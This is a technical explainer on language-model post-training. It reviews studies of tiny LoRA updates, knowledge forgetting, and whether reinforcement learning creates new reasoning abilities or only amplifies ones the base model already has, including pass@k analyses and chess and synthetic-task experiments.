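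The 13 numbers don't correspond to 13 weights. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) explains the method, TinyLoRA, which gives each weight matrix $m$ a small adjustment matrix

$$R_m = \sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i^{(m)}$$

The matrices $P_i^{(m)}$ are random and fixed, and training changes only the coefficients $v_i$. All the weight matrices share these coefficients, so changing one coefficient alters weights throughout the network. By comparison, ordinary LoRA, a common method for fine-tuning with less compute, trains about 2.5 million to 81 million parameters on Qwen2.5-7B.

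Twenty-six bytes can't hold instructions for solving mathematics problems, so nearly all of the ability must come from the frozen weights, and the training must have made the model use it more reliably. GSM8K is an easy test by current standards, but Morris and colleagues also recovered 90% of the improvement on harder mathematics tests while training a thousandth of the usual number of parameters.

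### Why a small change can have a large effect

A model generates each token based on the ones before it, so one early difference can change the whole answer. The agreement rate that Lin and colleagues report doesn't capture this, because their base model always continued the tuned model's text instead of its own. If two models agreed at 77.7% of positions, independently at each one, they would generate the same first ten tokens only about 8% of the time. The real chance is probably lower, because the models differ most at the start.

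Refusals show how a large change in behaviour can produce only a small average KL divergence per token. Suppose a base model opens its answer to a dangerous request with a refusal 1% of the time and otherwise complies, a tuned model opens with a refusal 99% of the time, and both would continue any given opening in the same way. The tuned model's KL divergence from the base model is then 4.5 nats for the whole answer, all of it from the opening. Averaged over 300 tokens, that is only 0.015 nats per token.

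A small change in the weights can have the same kind of effect. In the earlier example of France's capital, training only has to make the answer more likely than another quiz question. This change can matter more to a user than a large increase in knowledge, which is why the contractors preferred the small InstructGPT model to a base model over 100 times its size.

### How much knowledge post-training loses

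*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) compared nearly 30 pairs of models from before and after a training stage. It checked 12 benchmarks question by question, because gains on some questions can hide losses on others. A question counts as forgotten if the model answered it correctly before the stage and incorrectly afterwards, and as gained if the reverse happened.

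Some answers change just because the model is guessing. For questions with $k$ options, the researchers therefore subtract the forgetting they would expect from chance:

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1 - a_{\text{before}}}{k - 1} \, (1 - a_{\text{after}})$$

Here $a$ is the model's accuracy. If accuracy is 70% both times on a four-option test, the formula attributes 3 percentage points of forgetting to guessing. The table gives the corrected results. "Moderate" forgetting means 10–20% of questions.

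| Training stage | Forgetting | Gains |
|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code or mathematics | low to moderate | small |
| Instruction tuning of a base model | low to moderate, highest for culture and general knowledge | moderate, especially in mathematics |
| Reasoning training of a base model | mostly low, but moderate for knowledge and high for culture | large in mathematics and logic |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, little data | low | small, except in some mathematics |
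| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, much data | mixed | mixed |

Larger models generally forgot less. SFT and reinforcement learning on reasoning had similar effects, so Harmon and colleagues report them together. This similarity is evidence against Mukherjee and colleagues' suggestion that reinforcement learning may preserve pretrained abilities better because it changes fewer parameters. However, the models also differed in their data and starting points, so this isn't a controlled test.

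The measure probably overstates how much knowledge disappears. Some models trained on code put their answers inside Python programs, or gave a number when the answer should have been a letter. Harmon and colleagues acknowledge that a model may still hold knowledge that it no longer produces when asked. The prompts also included solved examples for base models but not for instruction-tuned models.

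They also tested a repair that takes little compute, averaging a model's weights with those from an earlier checkpoint. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and OpenThinker3-7B, even a small share of the earlier weights made performance worse. OpenThinker-7B improved slightly overall but lost a moderate share of its previously correct answers.

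## Can reinforcement learning add a capability the base model lacks?

Reinforcement learning can add a capability to a language model if the model already has the component skills and sometimes succeeds at problems of that kind. If every attempt fails, the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. On ordinary mathematics and coding benchmarks, most of the gain from short training runs is elicitation, because the trained model mainly gets better at problems the base model could already sometimes solve. Researchers still disagree about whether longer runs do more than this, and about how different a behaviour has to be to count as new.

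In games such as Go, reinforcement learning has produced superhuman players without pretraining. This would not work for a language model, because an untrained network with K2-Horizon's vocabulary of 250,624 tokens would write a particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁵⁴ attempts. Pretraining has to make correct answers likely enough for reinforcement learning to find them, and researchers disagree about how much further reinforcement learning can then improve the model.

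DeepSeek-R1-Zero made the question prominent. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained it by applying RLVR directly to a base model, without any supervised fine-tuning first, including on worked examples of long reasoning. Researchers now call this recipe zero-RL. Models trained with RLVR checked their own work and tried alternative approaches, which led many researchers to conclude that the training had created new ways of reasoning.

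### Giving the base model more attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested that conclusion in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by letting base models try each problem many times. They compared the base models Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) with versions that other researchers had trained by zero-RL on mathematics problems. The benchmarks ranged from grade-school arithmetic to AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students.

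The RL-trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Models with stronger training recipes started as much as 30 points ahead but eventually fell behind too. The same happened in coding and in visual mathematics, where the starting models had already had some fine-tuning.

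Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k for large k. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 10% of its attempts. Its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@64 is 99.9%. If training makes it solve the first problem every time and the second never, both scores become 50%. Yue and colleagues found that training increased both the number of problems with accuracy near 100% and the number with accuracy of zero. In one of their own runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell steadily.

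They also found that the trained model's reasoning was not unusual by the base model's standards. The base model assigned the trained model's answers about the same probability as the most likely of its own answers. This check covered only two AIME problems, with 16 answers per problem from each model. The base model's rare correct answers to the hardest AIME problems were often long and included self-checking, so zero-RL probably didn't introduce that behaviour.

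Distillation gave a different result. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on reasoning written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, clearly beat its base model across the whole range of k. So the test can detect an expansion in capability. But DeepSeek-R1 itself learned to reason partly through reinforcement learning, so it remains unclear whether reinforcement learning gave DeepSeek-R1 capabilities that its own base model lacked.

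*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identified 29 grade-school problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but got right after reinforcement learning. Given 64 sampled attempts at each problem, the base model solved all 29 at least once, and on average 23.5% of its attempts were correct. The same paper reports that 2,000 further training steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% under lenient scoring. The researchers count this as a modest gain in reasoning, but the higher average doesn't rule out that the base model could already solve the extra problems.

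### Getting the gains without training

If reinforcement learning mostly makes likely answers likelier, a different way of sampling from the base model should have a similar effect. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this. They raised the base model's probability for each whole answer to a power α and sampled from the result:

$$p_\alpha(y) \propto p(y)^\alpha$$

With α at 4, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

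The power distribution sharpens the probabilities of whole answers, whereas lowering the temperature sharpens each token's probabilities separately. Suppose a model has three possible answers. One begins with A and has a probability of 0.4, and two begin with B and have probabilities of 0.3 each. With the same exponent, low-temperature sampling starts with B 83% of the time, because B is the more likely first token. The power distribution starts with A 61% of the time, because A leads to the most likely complete answer. Sharpening whole answers therefore less often chooses first tokens that are likely overall but lead only to less likely answers.

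Nobody can compute the power distribution exactly, because it involves every possible answer. Karan and Du approximate it, without training or a verifier, by generating the answer in blocks of 192 tokens. After each block, the algorithm picks a random earlier position, rewrites the text from there, and keeps or rejects the new version according to the probability the base model assigns to each version. It does this ten times per block, so an answer takes about nine times as many tokens as usual.

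The table gives their single-attempt scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The GRPO version had trained on problems like those in MATH500. HumanEval tests coding and GPQA tests science.

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Training with GRPO raised the model's MATH500 score by 28.9 points. Without that training, power sampling raised it by 25.2 points, and lowering the temperature raised it by 19.4. So for this model and test, at least two thirds of the gain from reinforcement learning required no new capability. This fits reports that even random rewards can improve some models.

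Power sampling also beat GRPO by nearly 60 points on HumanEval with another model, Phi-3.5-mini, but that comparison is less informative because part of the lead comes from GRPO lowering the model's score from 21.3% to 13.4%.

The method works only if the base model's most likely complete answers tend to be correct. On MATH500, its advantage over the base model disappeared at high k, as expected if the method only redistributes probability. The result therefore does not show what reinforcement learning can do on problems where the base model's likely answers are all wrong.

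### Training for longer

NVIDIA researchers reached the opposite conclusion from Yue and colleagues in 2025 with ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). Their model, Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B, succeeded in every attempt at some tasks that its starting model never solved, however many answers they sampled. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a separate NVIDIA report on prolonged training, gives gains over the starting model of 54.8 points on logic puzzles, 25.1 on science reasoning, 18.1 on instruction following, 14.7 on mathematics and 13.9 on coding. The gains were smallest in mathematics and coding, where Yue and colleagues did most of their testing. Developers already train models heavily on both, so there was probably less left to learn.

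ProRL started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. It is therefore evidence that reinforcement learning can go beyond the model it starts from, but it isn't a comparison with a base model. Some of the skills that the training combined may have come from distillation.

ProRL also changed the objective. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey with later updates, explains that ordinary RLVR stalls after a few hundred steps because the policy has moved so far from the reference model that the KL penalty outweighs the reward. ProRL periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy, which brings the penalty back to zero. The formula for the optimal policy shows how much this could matter. If each round reaches its optimum before the reference model is replaced, then after $m$ rounds

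$$\pi^{(m)}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{\,m \, r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In the earlier example, an answer starts with a probability of one in a billion, the reward gap is 1 and β is 0.1. The answer's probability rises to about 0.002% after one round, 33% after two and more than 99.9% after three. In theory, enough resets remove any limit that the penalty sets.

The penalty can't explain the results of Yue and colleagues, though. They left it out of their own training runs, and pass@256 still fell. When they added a weak penalty, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 got much worse.

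### Absent or only rare

If a policy solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of $G$ attempts contains at least one success with probability

$$1 - (1 - p)^G$$

GRPO learns nothing from a group without a success. The table shows how quickly the signal disappears.

| Chance of success per attempt | Groups of 16 with a success | Attempts for a 50% chance of one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 56% | 14 |
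| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 693 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16% | about 6,900 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0000016% | about 693 million |

At a success rate of 1 in 10,000, the policy would need more than 430 groups of 16 answers to the same problem for an even chance of a single correct answer. GRPO would then weight that answer heavily. In a group with one correct answer out of 16, the correct answer's rescaled score is 3.87, compared with −0.26 for each of the others.

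More attempts per prompt help in proportion to their number, at least while successes are rare. NVIDIA reports in *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* that ProRL's gains shrank after thousands of steps and that performance sometimes got worse. Its proposed remedy, BroRL, samples more attempts per prompt.

Training on easier problems can help much more than making extra attempts at a hard one. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 40% of the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 10,000 attempts, so reinforcement learning on that problem alone would almost never produce a reward and would make little progress. But the model solves a five-step problem of the same kind 1% of the time, so about 15% of groups of 16 attempts would contain a success. If training on the shorter problems raises the accuracy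 of each step to 80%, the model will solve the ten-step problem in about 11% of attempts.

Pass@k can't cleanly distinguish a missing capability from a rare one. If a model fails all 1,024 attempts at a problem, its true success rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, about one in every 22 groups of 16 attempts would contain a success, which is enough for an ordinary training run to reinforce them. So even when a test finds no successes, training may only be amplifying ones that were too rare for the test to find.

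Guessing can inflate a model's score when it gets many attempts. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of getting the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems to check for lucky guesses. On grade-school problems with an accuracy below 5%, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 it got right. On AIME, it had one for five of the six they could judge. Guessing also can't easily explain the coding results, because a program has to pass every test. So guessing probably inflated the scores somewhat without causing the overall pattern.

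Li and Liu respond to the problem of rare successes by changing the definition. They ask which behaviours a model can produce within a realistic budget, and call that set its accessible support. Training that changes probabilities within the set is elicitation, and training that extends the set is creation. They distinguish four situations:

- The model already produces the behaviour reliably, and training stabilises it.
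- The behaviour is rare but turns up with enough sampling, and training amplifies it.
- The behaviour lies behind a barrier, because reaching it takes a series of unlikely intermediate steps that ordinary sampling rarely completes.
- The behaviour is out of reach, and the model needs new information or a different training process.

Their distinction differs from the one between SFT and reinforcement learning. SFT on a stronger model's solutions can create a capability, while reinforcement learning often only amplifies one. They argue that crossing a barrier requires something besides a reward for the final result, such as search, rewards for intermediate steps, or tools.

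Under this definition, whether a training run created a capability depends on the sampling budget, an awkward consequence that its proponents accept. If a skill appears about once in 5,000 attempts, someone who samples 100 answers from the base model will probably miss it and count it as new after training, while someone who samples 100,000 will probably find it. Asking how much sampling a training run replaces is therefore more useful than arguing over whether the capability is new.

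### Teaching the parts and testing the whole

Pretraining corpora are so large that researchers can't tell which skills a base model has already learned. Several groups have therefore built artificial tasks in which they control what the model knows before reinforcement learning begins.

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, a paper at the ICLR 2026 conference, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught 25 functions to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each function transformed a string, for example by reordering its characters, and had a meaningless name such as func_16. In the first stage, the model solved problems with the definitions in view. The researchers then fine-tuned it on its correct solutions with the definitions removed, so that it had to remember what each function did. In the second stage, the model trained on some of the functions and was tested on combinations of the others.

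| Second stage of training | One function | Two nested | Three nested | Four nested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | about 90% | below 25% | near 0% | near 0% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | – | 64% | about 30% | about 15% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers to pairs | – | 15% | at most 2.6% | – |

Before the second stage, accuracy was about 5% with three nested functions and 1% with four. Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions improved both, although the model had never trained on more than two functions at once. It also raised pass@k on hard combinations where the starting model scored close to zero. Most of the remaining mistakes were in applying single functions, not in combining them. The skill carried over to Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, only if the model had already learned the puzzle's basic operations. In that case, accuracy on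 third-level problems reached 35%.

The third row of the table shows rejection fine-tuning, in which the model generates answers and is then trained with SFT on the correct ones. Like reinforcement learning, this method learns from the model's own successes, and it used the same problems, yet it hardly helped.

The first row may explain an earlier negative result. *OMEGA* (2025) tested whether a model could combine separate mathematical skills after reinforcement learning on each one. Accuracy on the individual skills was often above 69%, but the model almost always failed on problems that required two skills together. Yuan and colleagues point out that this training never rewarded the model for combining skills. Their model also failed to combine functions when it was trained only on single ones.

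However, Llama was pretrained on a great deal of code, which is full of nested function calls. Reinforcement learning may have brought out a general tendency to work from the inside out that the model already had from pretraining. To rule this out, researchers need a model whose entire pretraining they control.

#### A model with known pretraining

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026, earlier titled *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*), Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe trained a small model from scratch on an invented grammar. Each of the grammar's 20 symbols can expand into one or more short strings. For example, b might become dff. The pretraining text consists of chains of single steps, each of which either expands a symbol or contracts a string back into its symbol.

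In the reinforcement learning task, the model gets a long string and has to contract it to the one symbol it came from, writing out each step within 256 tokens. A solution in single steps fits within that limit only at the easiest of five levels, so the model has to find shortcuts at the harder ones. The reward depends only on the format and the final symbol, so invalid steps don't reduce it.

With 1,024 attempts, the pretrained model solved 10 of the 16 test problems at the easiest level, 3 at the second, 1 at the third and none at the two hardest. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems at the hardest levels with 16 attempts, although these levels were harder than any in the training set.

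The researchers could check every step against the grammar. At first, the successful solutions consisted mostly of single contractions. After about 5,000 training steps, the model began to merge consecutive contractions into one step. For example, if ae contracts to c, and bc contracts to a, the model could write that bae contracts to a. These merged steps outnumbered single ones after about 12,500 training steps, and by the end the model was mostly reusing merged steps it had found earlier.

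Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first and then levelled off. It tried plenty of shortcuts too, but most were invalid. The mathematics of GRPO explains the difference. Suppose that $n$ of the $G$ answers in a group succeed, and that a certain kind of step appears in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures. GRPO's push towards that step is proportional to

$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G - n}$$

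If an invalid step appears in two of four successes and nine of twelve failures, its rate among successes minus its rate among failures is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, so GRPO makes the step rarer. Rejection fine-tuning discards the failures and trains on the full text of the successes, including the two that contain the invalid step.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can build a procedure that wasn't practically available before, though how much it added depends on the token limit. The pretrained model already knew every rule it needed, but at the hard levels a solution in single steps was too long to fit, however often the model tried. Reinforcement learning taught it to solve these problems in fewer steps, when in principle it could have solved them in single steps with a higher limit.

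The researchers also varied how often contractions followed one another in the pretraining chains. When this was rare, reinforcement learning never reliably produced merged steps. Adding more contractions without linking them together didn't help.

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the main experiment with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits. They gave the logic gates unfamiliar names and first fine-tuned the model to remove one gate at a time. This model rarely solved problems beyond the token limit, even with 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems at each of four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts per problem. It also correctly used a shortcut that training had never required on seven of the nine circuits where it applied. Part of the gain may come from undoing what SFT had just taught the model, which was to work one gate at a time.

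#### Problems at the edge of competence

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested which training problems produce new abilities. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems that take 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then ran GRPO on 200,000 samples from one of four difficulty ranges. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right, which rules out lucky guesses.

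Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on problems of 2 to 10 operations but never raised pass@128 on them, whichever problems the model trained on. Training on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the pretrained model occasionally solved, did raise pass@128 on problems of that length and on problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the pretrained model almost always failed. The largest gain was 42 points. Training on problems that were already familiar or far too hard worked less well.

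Zhang and colleagues argue that this reconciles the two sides. Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and coding, which pretraining covers heavily, while the studies that found new abilities used tasks with little pretraining coverage. This explanation also fits the uneven gains in *Scaling Up RL*. It fits the arithmetic of ten-step problems too, because solving problems just beyond the familiar range improves the steps that longer problems need.

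They found a similar threshold for subject matter. The models learned complex problems in one setting, such as animals in a zoo, but only the simplest problems in another, such as teachers in a school. Reinforcement learning could carry the complex skills over to the second setting, even for the hardest problems, when that setting made up 1% of the pretraining data, but not when it made up 0.1% or less.

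#### Where reinforcement learning added nothing

Two other controlled studies found less evidence that reinforcement learning adds capabilities. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, models including Qwen3-8B wrote programs in a small language with 119 basic operations, which they could not do before fine-tuning. SFT taught them to combine operations, provided that no simpler program could solve the examples. Reinforcement learning with GRPO or the older algorithm PPO then preserved this skill but did not extend it.

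A difference between the tasks may explain why the results conflict with those of Yuan and colleagues. Their prompts, such as func_2(func_16(x)), give the functions and their order, so the model only has to apply them. In the programming task, the model is given inputs and outputs and has to work out which operations to combine. Reinforcement learning may be better at teaching a model to carry out a given plan than to find one.

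*Select and Improve* (2026) supports a similar distinction. It fine-tuned models on solutions that reasoned only forwards, only backwards, or in a direction chosen at random. After reinforcement learning, the one-directional models could apply their skills to problems of six to nine steps, up from two to five. Accuracy then levelled off at about 60% for forward reasoning and 50% for backward reasoning, because neither model improved on the type of problem that suited the other strategy. The model trained on both strategies learned to choose the right one for each problem. So reinforcement learning extended the strategies the models already had to longer problems, but didn't give the one-directional models the strategy they lacked.

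### Predicting whether training will work

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, proposes that, before reinforcement learning, we measure how often the model produces a complete correct solution and how well it performs each component skill on its own. If both are high, training should amplify what the model can already do. If only the component skills are present, the difficulty is in combining them. If both are low, the model needs more teaching first.

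To test this, Qu taught three small models operations on five-digit strings. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, and operation G adds three to the first digit, starting again from zero after nine. The test problems combined two to four of these operations. Qu prepared six versions of each model and trained each version with 150 GRPO updates. The table gives pass@64 before and after this training.

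| What the model learned first | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% |
| F, then 100 mixed examples | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% |
| F, then 300 mixed examples | 3.3 → 37.6% | 2.0 → 24.2% | 9.3 → 55.1% |
| F and G separately | 0 → 0% | 0 → 50.0% | 0 → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 mixed examples | 18.0 → 48.2% | 63.3 → 99.1% | 7.3 → 32.2% |
| F and G, then 300 mixed examples | 89.3 → 100% | 98.7 → 99.8% | 53.3 → 97.1% |

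The first measurement predicted the outcome for 17 of the 18 versions. All nine that sometimes succeeded beforehand improved, and eight of the nine that never succeeded stayed at zero.

The exception was Gemma after it had learned F and G separately. It failed every test problem before training and solved half of them afterwards. Qu found in the training logs that Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Those few successes were apparently enough for learning to start, and by the end Gemma got the problems it could solve right about 95% of the time. Anyone looking only at the test scores would have concluded that reinforcement learning had created the skill from nothing.

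The second measurement was less useful. Two of the three models that had mastered both operations separately learned nothing from reinforcement learning. The models that had learned F and then trained on 300 mixed examples still failed almost every test of G by itself, yet they used G correctly in some complete solutions and improved a great deal with reinforcement learning. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't show that measuring component skills adds any predictive power. They do show how little supervision can be enough, since 200 more examples turned no progress into a large gain.

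All of this evidence comes from small models or artificial tasks. In 2026, AI systems proved mathematical results that had been open for years, so the finished systems can go beyond anything written in their training text, but these results don't show which stage of training supplied the ability. To find out, developers would have to give the base model the same tools, search procedure and number of attempts, and count how often it succeeded. Pass@k would be more trustworthy for computer-checked proofs than for AIME, because a model can guess a three-digit number but can't guess a proof that passes the check.

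## How does pretraining set what reinforcement learning can reach?

Better pretraining raises the score a model reaches with a given amount of reinforcement learning, and more pretraining data makes it improve faster. The mix of pretraining data also affects which problem-solving method reinforcement learning selects. Pretraining prepares some models so well that even reinforcement learning with random rewards raises their test scores. Most of the evidence comes from small models, because separating the effects of the two stages requires training many models from scratch.

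### Chess as a test case

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, ran every training stage on chess, where they knew exactly what the models had seen and a program could check every move. They pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, to predict the next token in human games from the website Lichess. The corpus contains only moves, each written as four tokens.

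SFT then taught the models to consider several lines of play before moving. For each of 33,000 puzzles, a pretrained 200-million-parameter model proposed continuations. The researchers wrote these out one after another as a reasoning trace and added the best continuation as the answer. In the last stage, they trained the models with GRPO on about 62,000 puzzles, giving a reward of 1 if every move matched the known best line and 0 otherwise. They had removed every pretraining game that passed through a puzzle's starting position, so the models could not have memorised what people played there.

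They used 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, with models of 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters, to fit a formula for the final score:

$$R = f(L) + g(N, T)\,(\log_{10} C - 20)$$

Here $R$ is pass@1 on puzzles of medium difficulty, $L$ is the pretraining loss on games held out from training, $N$ is the number of parameters and $T$ the number of pretraining tokens. $C$ is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, in arithmetic operations (FLOPs). At 10²⁰ FLOPs the second term is zero, so $f(L)$ is the score a model should reach with that much reinforcement learning. The fitted function is

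$$f(L) = 0.0314 + 129.85\,e^{-12.85L}$$

A small difference in loss has a large effect. The formula gives 14% for a model with a loss of 0.55 nats per token and 24% for a model with a loss of 0.50. According to a separate fit, the loss would not fall below about 0.41 nats however large the model and the corpus became. At that loss the formula gives 68%, though the researchers trained no model with a loss near that low.

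The function $g$ is the number of percentage points a model gains each time its reinforcement learning compute grows tenfold. It rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. Ten times as many tokens add between 1.6 and 1.9 percentage points to $g$, while model size has a smaller effect. A model pretrained on more games therefore starts with a higher score, and its lead grows as reinforcement learning compute increases.

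Shen and colleagues' formula had a typical error of about 2 points when they left out one run and predicted it from the others. The error rose to nearly 5 points when they predicted all the 680-million-parameter runs from smaller models, so the formula is less reliable for models larger than those it was fitted to. Pretraining loss predicted scores after a lot of reinforcement learning better than it predicted scores just after SFT, so testing the SFT model may miss differences between pretrained models that show up later.

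The formula describes a straight line, which can't continue forever because scores stop at 100%. Only the 20-million-parameter runs went on long enough to show where improvement would level off. The estimated ceilings of the ten runs ranged from 12% to 47%, although the models were the same size and had the same later training. Pretraining loss accounted for 90% of the variation in these ceilings. This is the most direct evidence that pretraining limits what reinforcement learning can reach, but it comes from very small models.

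#### Dividing a fixed budget

Each operation used for pretraining leaves one fewer for reinforcement learning. The researchers estimate that pretraining takes about $6N$ operations per token and reinforcement learning takes about $10N$: $2N$ to generate the token, $2N$ to compute its probability under the reference model for the KL penalty, and $6N$ to train on it.

For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5% at small total budgets to 32% at large ones. With little pretraining, the model played too badly for extra reinforcement learning to compensate. As the budget grew, the model learned less from each additional pretraining game, and reinforcement learning became the better use of compute. Extrapolating with the formula and letting model size grow with the budget gives a share of about 20% at 50 million parameters and 28% at 680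 million. The upward trend is robust, but the exact share matters little because quite different splits have almost the same predicted score.

These shares are for solving a puzzle on the first attempt. When models got 16 attempts (pass@16), reinforcement learning helped the smallest model, but the larger models' scores stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly. Extra pretraining often raised the larger models' pass@16 scores more than the same compute used for reinforcement learning. A developer who plans to sample many answers and check them would therefore want to use more of the compute budget for pretraining.

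#### Rare moves and wrong moves

The flat pass@16 scores resemble what Yue and colleagues found in mathematics. Shen and colleagues could also examine how the probability of every legal move had changed, which they did for a 50-million-parameter model on puzzles outside its training set.

On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already among the SFT model's top three. On harder puzzles, it more often lifted a correct move with a probability below 5% into the top three. It also more often raised the probability of a wrong top-ranked move while the correct move stayed outside the top three. In one hard puzzle, the pretrained model gave a wrong move a probability of about 95%. SFT spread the probability over many moves, and reinforcement learning then made the correct move the most probable, but another wrong move also kept a substantial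 share.

These opposite changes help explain why pass@1 can rise while pass@16 doesn't. They also show that reinforcement learning did more than sharpen the SFT model's preferences evenly. The researchers looked for a single exponent that would turn the old move probabilities into the new ones, as in Karan and Du's power sampling. The best-fitting exponent, 1.35, accounted for only 17% of the change. When they fitted a separate exponent to each position, the median share accounted for was 49%.

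A threshold of 5% is generous, though, because a move with a probability of 4% would turn up at least once in 28% of groups of eight attempts, the group size the researchers used. So the result shows that reinforcement learning can make uncommon moves common, but isn't evidence that reinforcement learning finds moves the model would practically never play.

#### The same pattern in mathematics

To check whether the relation holds for ordinary text, Shen and colleagues pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model on 200 billion tokens, 70% of them from mathematical web pages. They took 14 checkpoints between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens and gave each the same SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Checkpoints with a lower pretraining loss again scored higher after reinforcement learning, and the gain per tenfold increase in compute again rose with the logarithm of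 the pretraining tokens. But the loss falls as tokens accumulate in a single pretraining run, so this check can't separate the effect of a lower loss from the effect of more tokens.

### Changing what the model reads

The chess experiments varied the amount of pretraining data but not its style. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters on mathematical text mixed with up to three large collections of solved problems. Two of these, TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1, contain solutions written as code in recognisably different styles. The third, OpenMathInstruct2, contains solutions explained in words. The style of an answer therefore shows which collection the model is imitating.

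The researchers then used reinforcement learning on grade-school problems, rewarding only correct final answers. A 150-million-parameter model pretrained on all three collections at first mixed their styles. Within one pass through the problems, it wrote almost everything in TinyGSM's style, and its accuracy rose most during that switch.

Reinforcement learning usually moved the model to the style that was most accurate beforehand, but not always. One small model was pretrained on four passes through OpenMathInstruct1 for each pass through TinyGSM. At first, 62% of its answers were in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in the TinyGSM style, and reinforcement learning moved it to the TinyGSM style. When the researchers doubled the OpenMathInstruct1 data, the model started with a similar mix, and the TinyGSM style was still more accurate. This time reinforcement learning moved the model to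 the OpenMathInstruct1 style, and it finished with lower accuracy.

Model size also affected which style became dominant. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on the same three collections shifted to writing solutions in words, which was its rarest style at the start and less accurate than TinyGSM's. So a style's initial frequency and accuracy are not enough to predict whether it will become dominant. Perhaps a larger model has more room to improve at solutions in words.

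The formula for the optimal policy doesn't predict such a complete takeover, because two styles that both solve a problem should both remain. The takeover must come from the training process. A style that succeeds more often early on becomes more common, so the model trains on it more and gets better at it. With a stronger KL penalty, some answers in words remained alongside the TinyGSM style, and pass@1 was about the same.

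The pretraining mix also made a larger difference than reinforcement learning on MATH-500, a set of competition problems harder than the training problems. The 1-billion-parameter model whose only solved problems in pretraining came from TinyGSM scored 4.8% before reinforcement learning and 9.6% after. Adding OpenMathInstruct2 to the pretraining mix raised these scores to 33.4% and 43.6%. This comparison favours pretraining, because OpenMathInstruct2 includes problems modelled on those in MATH, while the reinforcement learning used only easier ones. The model pretrained with OpenMathInstruct2 also gained about twice as many points from the same reinforcement learning.

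### Changing the starting probability

Changing the pretraining mix changes many things at once. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) changed the probability of a single behaviour, which was producing the film line "life is like a box of chocolates" and its continuation. They used SFT to make the line more likely in one copy of each model. In another copy, they reversed this training, raising the loss on the line until its probability was close to zero. They then used reinforcement learning to reward models for producing the line exactly. The table gives the line's probability before and after reinforcement learning.

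| Model | Raised by SFT | Unmodified | Lowered by SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8 → 100% | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.8 → 99.6% | 3.5 → 99.9% | 0 → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.0 → 98.7% | 0.48 → 10.0% | 0 → 0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 8.0 → 92.5% | 0.31 → 0.71% | 0 → 0% |

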